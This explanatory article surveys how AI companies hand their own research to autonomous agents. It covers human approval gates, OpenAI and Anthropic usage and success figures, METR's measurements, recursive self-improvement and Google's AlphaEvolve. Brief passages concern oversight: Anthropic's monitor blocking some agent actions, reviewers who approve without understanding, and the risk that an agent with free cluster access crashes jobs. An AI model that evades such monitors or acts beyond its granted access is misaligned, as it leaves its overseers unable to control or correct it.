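# AI companies' use of autonomous research agents on their own models, and whether it lets one developer outpace others

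## What does it mean to let AI agents do a developer's own research?

A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Its researchers and engineers work to make each new model better than the last, and over the past few years these companies have given a growing part of that work to the models they already have. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls this practice "AI R&D automation", a term it uses for anything from asking a model to suggest hypotheses to running the whole process with teams of artificial researchers.

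The practice now relies on agents, which are AI models that take many steps on their own toward a goal, such as writing code, running it and reacting to the result. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent repairing a broken program reads the error messages, changes a line and runs the program again, repeating these steps until the program works or the agent gives up. *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic's account of its own working habits, reports that its staff copied short snippets from chatbots into their text editors between 2023 and 2025. Coding agents that could write and edit whole files followed, and by mid-2026 agents ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced in September 2026 that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research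 tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Much of this happens with models that the public cannot use. Internal use is a developer's use of its own models, often unreleased ones, inside the company. Anthropic's chart of its code output, for instance, has separate entries for the internal access and the release of Claude Mythos Preview. The gap between the two affects what outsiders can infer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old rate, but that this argument fails once the unreleased models are added to the graph.

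### One idea, six phases

Developers train a large model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A full-scale run is so expensive that researchers first try out changes on a small scale. The computing power they use for these trials is called experiment compute. Their goal, as OpenAI describes it, is to get an improvement into a "core" training run, one that produces a main model.

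Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, sorted this work into six phases in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026): decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It modelled its list on O\*NET, the database economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O\*NET's own entry for computer scientists is too vague to show which parts of an AI researcher's job a machine can do, so Epoch AI wrote more than sixty tasks of its own.

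Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from reinforcement learning if it were given easy problems before hard ones. Somebody must first decide whether the idea deserves people and chips that other projects also need. The researcher then designs a test, deciding how to measure difficulty, which small model to train, what to compare it with, and how large a gain would count as success. The next step is to write code that sorts the problems, modify the training program, and put together a set of problems rated by difficulty.

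Then the experiment runs. Epoch AI's description of this phase includes watching training runs for problems, fixing runs that falter, and keeping large clusters of chips busy and in repair. The researcher then analyses the results. The sorted problems may have helped, the gain may have been noise, or a bug may have let the model see some of the answers. The researcher shares the finding with colleagues, who look for flaws, and the process returns to the first phase, where somebody must decide whether to run a larger test. An idea that survives enough of these rounds goes into a core training run, where it has to work alongside every other change the company has made since the last model.

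Agents help more at some points on this route than at others. Epoch AI rated each of its tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement, and acknowledged that the ratings are subjective. OpenAI sorted its own agents' output by the same six phases and found growth in all of them during 2026, though high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. OpenAI also observed that a failure in any one part of the process can hold up the entire loop, so uneven help limits the overall gain. Epoch AI cautioned that automated research might one day follow a different route from human research, which its list of human tasks would miss.

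### How much a person checks

A human gate is a point where work stops until a person approves it. "Light gating" means there are few of these points. Gating is a matter of degree, but three levels describe most of what companies do.

At the tightest level of control, a person approves every step. This was the default in Anthropic's chatbot years, when code from the chatbot reached the company's systems only after someone had read it in one window and pasted it into another. A developer can keep the same control over an agent by making it ask permission before each command.

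In a looser arrangement, an agent finishes a whole piece of work and a person reviews the result. Anthropic described its ordinary software engineering this way in mid-2026, with its model, Claude, writing most of the code and the engineer "directing and reviewing". A second copy of Claude also checks each proposed change for defects before it can enter the shared codebase. That check may be a good one, but it does not require a person's approval.

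An incident Anthropic described shows the difference between these two levels. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, where a person would normally have needed two or three days. Requiring a human to approve every trial would have added a pause before each one. But an agent with free access to the cluster could also crash many jobs by itself, which is the reason to require approval.

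With the least human involvement, a person sets the goal and sees only the results. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 on an open AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The task was to close the gap between the weak model's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and roughly $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

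That result depended heavily on the rubric. An automated evaluator is a program that scores a proposed solution without a person looking at it. Where a good one exists, agents can try thousands of things and people can safely wait for the best. No such program exists for deciding which problem deserves a month of the company's chips. If a developer removes the human gate there, mistakes may go unnoticed until much later, after they have wasted a lot of resources. Light gating is therefore easier in the build and run phases than in the decide phase, and a single company may use all three levels on the same day.

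People can still be heavily involved in an agent's work when there are few gates. OpenAI found that, over the previous six months, more than half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. An engineer who interrupts an agent to correct it is steering it, even though the agent was not waiting for permission. Adding gates also doesn't guarantee good supervision. Chan and colleagues consider people to have oversight of AI research only to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it, so a tired reviewer who approves code without following it is a gate but provides very little oversight.

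### Four measures of speed

Reports of how much AI "speeds up" a company tend to slide between four different quantities.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Coding speed-up | How many times faster a person produces code with AI than without | The rest of the person's job |
| Researcher uplift | How many times more useful research output a person produces with AI, counting all parts of the job | Limits that the whole company shares, above all computing power |
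| R&D speed-up | How many times faster a whole company's research advances because of AI, given its computing power | Gains with causes other than AI |
| Pace of model improvement | The measured rate at which a developer's successive models get better | The reason they got better |

Anthropic is the only company with a recent public figure close to each of the four. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the code figure to estimate that researcher uplift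 from coding agents alone is more than twofold. That estimate assumes a line of code today is worth as much as one from before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

For the company as a whole, the number is smaller. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said AI had substantially increased its research speed, but had less than doubled it. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version had a central estimate just below two and allowed that the real figure might be higher. METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

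An eightfold rise in code is consistent with a rough doubling in the pace of improvement, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Someone who spends half the week on code, and whose coding becomes eight times faster, still needs a little over half the old time to finish the same work, and so works less than twice as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Faster researchers also share a limited supply of computing power, and an engineer who prepares eight experiments instead of one needs more of it to run them.

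Some of the extra code also has little to do with making models better. Anthropic's staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and do long-postponed cleanup that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's customer-facing interface a thousandfold. Such fixes probably help customers, but they don't make the next model more capable.

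A developer that buys many more chips may improve its models faster even without help from agents. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, though Lorica notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. News coverage tends to leave out such distinctions. AP (2026) led its story with the claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Readers could easily think this applied to all of the company's research, but METR had measured gains on well-defined tasks.

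### Getting ahead of rivals

Differential acceleration is a rise in one developer's pace of model improvement relative to its rivals' pace. If one company's pace doubles while a competitor's rises by half, the first company's pace has risen by a third relative to the second's. If both double, neither has gained on the other. (Chan and colleagues use similar words for a different question, whether automation speeds up dangerous capabilities more than the defences against them.) The leading developers all have agents, so an advantage would have to come from using them differently, and one obvious way is to require human approval at fewer steps.

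Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. It might turn a small advantage into a large one, because a developer slightly ahead would have slightly better agents, which would find improvements slightly sooner, and so on. Chan and colleagues list scarce computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into organisations among the things that could weaken this feedback loop. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and says that it has not reached that point. Others apply it to the gradual version already under way, so two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether RSI has begun.

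For light gating to let one developer outpace the rest, four things have to be true:

1. Agents can do a large share of the research with few human gates.
2. Their work speeds up research that ends in better models, and does not merely produce more code.
3. Limits on computing power, and the human review that remains, do not cancel the gain.
4. Rivals do not catch up at once, whether by copying the method or by learning the results.

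The argument depends on all of them. A company might hand nearly all of its research to its agents and still gain nothing on its competitors, because its chips were already in full use or because the competitors dropped their own gates a month later.

No company has published a direct comparison of lightly and heavily gated research. A good comparison would give two groups the same models, the same chips and similar problems, vary only the number of gates, and count the improvements that reached a core training run. Companies instead publish before-and-after figures from periods in which several things changed at once. OpenAI's researchers, for example, ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. METR had far better access than any other outsider for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration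 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

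## How much of their research do AI companies now hand to agents?

Two years ago the companies had little to report except how much code their models wrote. In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The figure covered all of Google's software, and most Google engineers do not train AI models, so it was weak evidence of how much AI contributed to research.

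A month later, METR tested research skill more directly with RE-Bench, a benchmark that gave agents and human experts the same seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as making a training program run faster. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. But the experts gained more from extra time, and with 32 hours they outscored the agents two to one.

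OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun to publish counts of what their agents do. Each company did its own counting, often using one of its own models as the judge.

### Agent hours and dollars at OpenAI

OpenAI published its first figures on agent use in its research organisation in September 2026. It added up the coding agents' running time and divided by eight hours to get "agent-workdays". In mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the human total. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The agent-workday count misses some of the agents' work because the tools change quickly.

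OpenAI priced its agents' work at what an outside customer would pay. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 a day, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read the values off OpenAI's chart and put the median near zero in February, around $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August, with most of the climb after July. He guessed that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, one better model changed researchers' habits more than months of practice with the old ones. But the dollar figure can also rise because a newer model costs more to run, even if the agents do the same amount of work.

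Counting tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write, avoids the pricing problem. In a separate study of its whole workforce, OpenAI found that median token use in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, compared with 27 times in engineering and 13 times in the legal department. *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the research department's use had reached 124 times its December level by August. These multiples are so large partly because the median researcher had used agents only modestly at the start of the year.

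On 18 November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The Rundown AI (2026), in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, listed its October figures. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day, about four times the August amount. Agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the heaviest users used as much as $23,000 a day. The 5.7 is not quite comparable with the earlier 3.1, because OpenAI divided the first by the number of researchers and the second by the hours people worked. The figures show that agent use rose, but not precisely enough to say it nearly doubled in two months.

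Use also varied widely around these averages. In August a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than ten times as much as the median one. Fortune (2026) described a few users who seemed comfortable running many agents, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly, so a small group of enthusiasts probably accounted for much of the 3.1. If two thirds of researchers really ran four agents at once by October, the habit had spread. But OpenAI's September method counted the helpers that an agent starts on its own as well as the agents a person starts, so a researcher who typed a single request might appear to be running five agents.

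### What the agents work on

Agents' output grew unevenly across Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. 龙 took the increases up to August from OpenAI's charts. Code for research and infrastructure grew the most, by about 198,000 tokens per researcher per day. Technical help and review grew by about 159,000, and starting, watching and debugging experimental runs by about 133,000. So agents' work has spread from the build phase into the run phase, where people once spent their time waiting for jobs and looking for the cause of a crash.

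OpenAI has some evidence for this that does not depend on a model's judgement. Researchers who need technical help from another team post in an internal channel, and the number of posts there fell during 2026. OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken on those requests. Attendance also fell at the office hours where some teams help researchers troubleshoot experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Fortune wrote that several teams had stopped, but OpenAI's own account mentions only one. People tend to stop asking colleagues for help only when they have something else that works, so this small statistic is stronger evidence than it may seem.

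Agents could influence what the company works on even though planning makes up very little of their output, because tokens are a poor measure of planning. Somebody can drop a research project in one sentence, while the code for that project runs to thousands of lines. Even an agent that made half of a team's decisions would spend few tokens on them.

Statements by OpenAI and its staff about planning are more informative. In September the company said that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale or pause a system. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality output. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pre-training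 for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. This is only interview evidence, and the insights may have needed a good deal of human selection, but the researchers were describing agents that contributed to the design of a leading model.

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

Running time measures how much work researchers hand to agents, but not how often the agents succeed. To estimate success rates, OpenAI had an AI classifier read a random 2% of conversations from January to July. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and looked for evidence of how it turned out. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. This was sensible, but it may have inflated the success rates, since agents generally do best on work that is easy to check.

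Success rates generally rose between January and July, with people often stepping in on the longer tasks. The November figures, according to The Rundown AI, are for tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed over those months, so better models may not be the whole explanation. Researchers may also have learned which jobs to delegate. This could matter a lot, because in Udinmwen's account agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model to produce answers). If a team divided its requests evenly between these two kinds of work, about 52% would succeed. If it then learned to send four checks for every coding task, its success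 rate would rise to about 68% with the same agents. OpenAI's figures probably reflect both better models and better delegation, but the share of each is unknown.

OpenAI's claim to have an "automated research intern" may well be true as worded. Its definition covers some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but sets no success rate. At the October rates, agents finish about a third of the tasks that take four to eight hours, so they can no doubt complete some longer ones, especially with a person guiding them. But they need help more often than most managers would accept from a human intern.

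Even so, OpenAI's staff value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents, though the question was hypothetical.

### Code and judgement at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, came out three months before OpenAI's first report. According to the paper, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, became available in February 2025.

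Anthropic arrived at the 80% by tracing merged lines of production code back to Claude. Its leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people. Neither figure is directly comparable with Google's from 2024, because Google counted new code across a huge company, while Anthropic's 80% covers production code at a company whose main product is the model.

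The essay's other well-known number, eight times as much code per engineer, has two baselines. Anthropic compared the present with 2021 to 2025 in the opening paragraphs, but the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 in the detailed section. The 2024 baseline is safer to use because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and was already climbing in 2025.

The share of lines Claude writes doesn't show who made the decisions. An engineer might design a program in detail and leave only the typing to Claude, or describe a problem in one sentence and accept whatever Claude returns. Anthropic has published three measurements that come closer to showing who decides, but all of them require some care to interpret.

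One measure is the success rate of coding sessions. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer is unsure what the answer should look like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. The 76% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic grouped tasks by how open-ended they were and OpenAI by how long they would take a person. An open-ended problem might take twenty minutes or a month.

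The second is a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the same starting code about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and that real training runs will speed up far less. The improvement between the two models is still very large, but it is poor evidence about the rest of research because a program can check every attempt at this kind of work.

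Anthropic tested its models' research judgement on 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had chosen a direction that led the session astray. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

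The 64% result doesn't prove that Claude now has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person was wrong. Almost any sensible alternative has a good chance of beating a known mistake. When the company ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had already made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So handing these choices to Claude would help only if researchers went wrong often enough, and the essay has no figure for how often they do. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than the 64% itself, since every model faced the same moments.

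### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February. By Anthropic's definition, Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

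*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes Anthropic's method in some detail. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude graded the result on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. More than 90% of the work was at or above the level where AI "collaborates", but none was fully autonomous. To get the final shares, Anthropic weighted each task by human working time, which is fairer than weighting by tokens because long-winded output doesn't make a task count for more.

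The increase from under 1% to 26% in six months may reflect a transformation, but a modest improvement could also have produced it. The index counts a task as led by Claude only once its grade passes a threshold, and many tasks may have been just below that threshold in February. The grader is also a copy of Claude, so it could make the same mistakes as Claude about what Claude contributes. Even so, the index covers parts of the job that code counts miss, and it shows that nearly all of Anthropic's research now substantially involves AI.

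### Google, Meta and the companies that reveal less

Google has started to release data similar to OpenAI's in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. (A model card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and limits.) In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared both companies' internal results with forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam estimated how long a task could be, in human working time, before agents inside each company fell below an 80% success rate. The estimates work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam also projected the benchmark trend forward to the best model of 1 September, which gave 26.7 hours.

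The 12-minute figure is consistent with agents finishing nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Agents would then fail at a fair number of short tasks and succeed at a fair number of long ones. Managers therefore need somebody to check the result of even a ten-minute job.

Naam overstates the conflict with the benchmarks in at least one respect. Benchmark writers make sure that each task has a clear goal and a solution, but researchers at work make requests that are vague or turn out to be impossible, and nobody could succeed at those. (Naam lists the impossible tasks among the criticisms the article received.) Some of the gap therefore comes from the tasks rather than the agents. The internal figures are still the better guide to how much research agents can take over, because a company's own research is full of vague and impossible requests.

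METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers March to June of that year, when METR staff examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and saw nonpublic information about how the companies used them. The review did not include xAI or any Chinese developer. METR used the information for a report on catastrophic risks, whose main purpose was not to rank the four companies by how much research they had automated.

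### What METR's own tests add

METR also measures models directly, without relying on a company's account of its own staff. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, which METR said was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

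On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The title states the main result, and the update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Part of the difficulty is that METR originally rated tasks by timing people as they did them, which is slow and expensive when the work lasts weeks. METR had to estimate how long some of the new tasks would take.

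When METR added more open-ended tasks, the results were much less impressive, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own researchers scored the proposals and found none useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

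The evaluation test bears directly on AI research. OpenAI lists writing evaluations among the steps that every model improvement depends on, since researchers need to know whether a change helped before they can decide whether to keep it. METR tested public models, and the companies' unreleased ones may do better. Still, the result fits poorly with Anthropic's 64%. An agent might be good at noticing that a debugging session has gone wrong and still not know what is worth measuring.

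The difference probably arises because developers have improved their models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer automatically. By contrast, it may take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended tasks, and welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests.

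### More hours, unknown results

A more basic weakness of usage counts is that they measure the work that goes into research, not its results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out in September that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much science. A researcher might set four agents on the same problem and keep only the best answer, but the count would include all four agents' hours. An agent that watched a training run overnight would log more than a workday, where a person might have checked it twice. Agents' hours also include failed attempts.

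The companies also publish their figures in different units. OpenAI counts hours, dollars and finished tasks. Anthropic counts merged lines of code and the share of work that Claude leads. Google's model card allows an estimate of how long a task its agents can reliably handle. These figures don't show which of the three has handed over the most research, let alone which has gained the most from doing so.

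Hours of use also don't measure how closely people monitor the agents. Anthropic has published some partial figures on this. According to IT之家, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a person.

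## What has AlphaEvolve changed in Google's training and data centres?

Google has published the results of some of its agents' work, mostly from AlphaEvolve, a coding system that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced in May 2025. AlphaEvolve changes a program thousands of times, runs each version, and builds on the ones that score well. Google has used it on the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, on the code that trains its Gemini models, and on the circuits of its own AI chips.

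Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, argued that the system is no more an agent than a desk calculator is, because an agent has to act on something. AlphaEvolve does fit the AI companies' looser use of the word, but it has much less freedom than a coding agent such as Claude Code. It can only change code that a person has marked, and a fixed program controls the order of the steps.

### From a starting program to a better one

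Google's data-centre scheduler, Borg, is a good example of how the method works. Borg places each incoming job on a machine that has room for it. If a machine runs out of memory while many of its processors are idle, no other job can use those processors. To limit this waste, Borg ranks the available machines with a short formula that compares what the job needs with what each machine has free.

Before AlphaEvolve can start a search, a person has to supply a complete program, with markers around the part that may change, and an automated evaluator (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). For Borg, the program was the formula already in use, and the evaluator was a simulator that used historical records of jobs and machines in Google's data centres. The person can also add equations, research papers or hints.

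AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an earlier program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A Gemini model proposes a change, in the form of passages to find in the code and text to replace them with.
3. AlphaEvolve makes the change and runs the evaluator on the new program.
4. It stores the program and its score in the database.

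Many copies of this loop run at once. The 2025 version used a small, fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a bigger one for occasional better suggestions. AlphaEvolve runs easy tests on each candidate program first and saves the tests that need more computing power for those that pass, so a broken program wastes little of it.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps good programs of several different kinds. If it kept only the best program, every later attempt would be a small change to that one, and the search would soon get stuck. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a similar system at Amazon and, in *CompoundingKernel*, reported evidence that this variety helps. For about a third of their 235 problems, the winning program descended from one that had been more than 10% slower than the best available at the time.

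For Borg, the search produced a formula a few lines long. Novikov and colleagues tested it on recent records that the search had not used, found that it beat the production formula, and deployed it across the fleet. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have sat idle. The formula had been in production for more than a year when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the system. Google chose a formula rather than a neural network to do the ranking so that engineers could read and debug it.

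People chose the problem, wrote the simulator and decided to deploy the result, but nobody had to approve the programs AlphaEvolve generated in between.

### Gains in training and chip design

Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying huge matrices. A kernel is a small program that does one such multiplication on a chip. To make it fast, engineers divide the matrices into blocks, called tiles, that suit the chip's memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that chooses tile sizes for an important kernel in Gemini's training. The evaluator timed each version on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

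The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one Google's experts had written, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues held back half of the matrix shapes from the search to check that the rule also worked on those. The rule affects only how the chip divides the work, so a bad one could slow the kernel but not make its results wrong.

AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used method for the central calculation in today's language models. It edited the low-level code that Google's compiler produces, which engineers rarely touch. The FlashAttention kernel became 32% faster than the compiler's already optimised version (the public announcement gives "up to" 32.5%), and the code around it became 15% faster. Google runs the model in question to produce answers, so the speedup did not shorten training. The evaluator compared each candidate's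 output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

The fourth result from 2025 was an edit that removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit. Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and the edit went into an upcoming TPU. However, later design tools independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

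By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in TPU design, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of its first year. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described one of its circuits as counterintuitive yet efficient, and said the circuit had gone into the next generation of TPUs. The review includes no figure for how much the chips improved, and no new figure for Gemini's training time.

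The review also credits AlphaEvolve with finding better cache policies in two days, where people had needed months. A cache is a small, fast memory next to a processor, and its policy decides what to discard when it is full. The claim appears to refer to *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which connected AlphaEvolve to a chip simulator. In two days, this system produced a policy that made a simulated four-core processor 5.3% faster than the best earlier policy did, on records of Google's own workloads. The "months" are an estimate of how long a human team would have taken.

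Gupta and colleagues made a fairer comparison on an older benchmark that researchers had studied for years. Their system took 18 days to find a 0.9% improvement. After asking the designers of earlier policies how long their work had taken, they estimated that the system was three to five times as fast as people. This is still a good result, but a much smaller speedup than two days against several months.

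Two other results in the review concern ordinary software. AlphaEvolve reduced "write amplification" in Spanner, one of Google's databases, by 20%, meaning that Spanner writes a fifth less data to storage for each unit it is asked to store. AlphaEvolve also suggested new compiler strategies that cut the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%. These savings are useful to a company of Google's size, but they do little to speed up AI research.

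### What the percentages are worth

AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, which cut training time by only 1%, or one day in a 100-day run. The kernel now needs 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its old time, a saving of 19%. If that saving equals 1% of the whole run, the kernel used to take up about 0.01/0.19, or roughly 5%, of the run. By Amdahl's law, even a kernel that took no time could therefore save only about 5%.

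The 0.7% recovered by better scheduling saves Google a lot of money, since it would otherwise have to buy those machines. But it is small compared with the rate at which AI companies add computing power. A fleet that doubles every nine months grows by about 0.25% a day, so an extra 0.7% equals less than three days of growth. The formula keeps recovering 0.7% as the fleet expands, so the company stays those few days ahead of where it would have been, but the lead doesn't widen. Google's whole fleet also runs search and email, and probably grows more slowly. If it doubled every three years, the 0.7% would equal eleven days of growth.

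Many small gains can multiply, particularly when they come at different levels. Suppose that better circuits made Google's chips 5% faster. Together with 1% less training time and 0.7% more usable machines, this would give 1.05 × 1.01 × 1.007, or about 7% more training from the same budget. A fleet that doubles every nine months grows that much in less than four weeks. Doubling the amount of training would take about seventy gains of 1%.

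Gains of this kind also get harder to find. In Amazon's kernel search, the first 2% of candidates produced 81% of the total improvement. But new chips keep creating new work. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) notes that a new generation of hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes the old kernels obsolete. An automated search can then start again, though some of its gains will only restore the efficiency the company had on the old chips.

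Saving engineers' time may matter more than saving chip time. Novikov and colleagues report that optimising the Gemini kernel went from several months of engineering (weeks, according to the public announcement) to days of automated experiments. An engineer who gets two months back can work on something that could yield more than 5%. But these figures leave out the human work of writing the evaluator, choosing the settings and checking the result. Davis complained in June 2025 that Google had not published how much human time its results took, how many attempts failed, or how much computing power it used. Gupta and colleagues are more open about the human work. To find out why their winning cache policy worked, they had to remove its parts and restore them one at a time, and they expect this kind of checking to remain a major bottleneck.

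AlphaEvolve is also a small but real example of AI improving the process that makes AI. Gemini models propose the changes, and one of those changes cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A gain of that size is far too small to keep this cycle of improvement going by itself.

### Work that comes with its own score

AlphaEvolve can run for days without anyone's approval because the solutions to its problems can be scored automatically. Klarna, a payments company, used it to speed up the training of one of its largest models and tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). At ten minutes per program, an engineer would have needed about 1,000 hours to review them all, or about half a working year. Most of that time would have gone on programs that the search would discard anyway.

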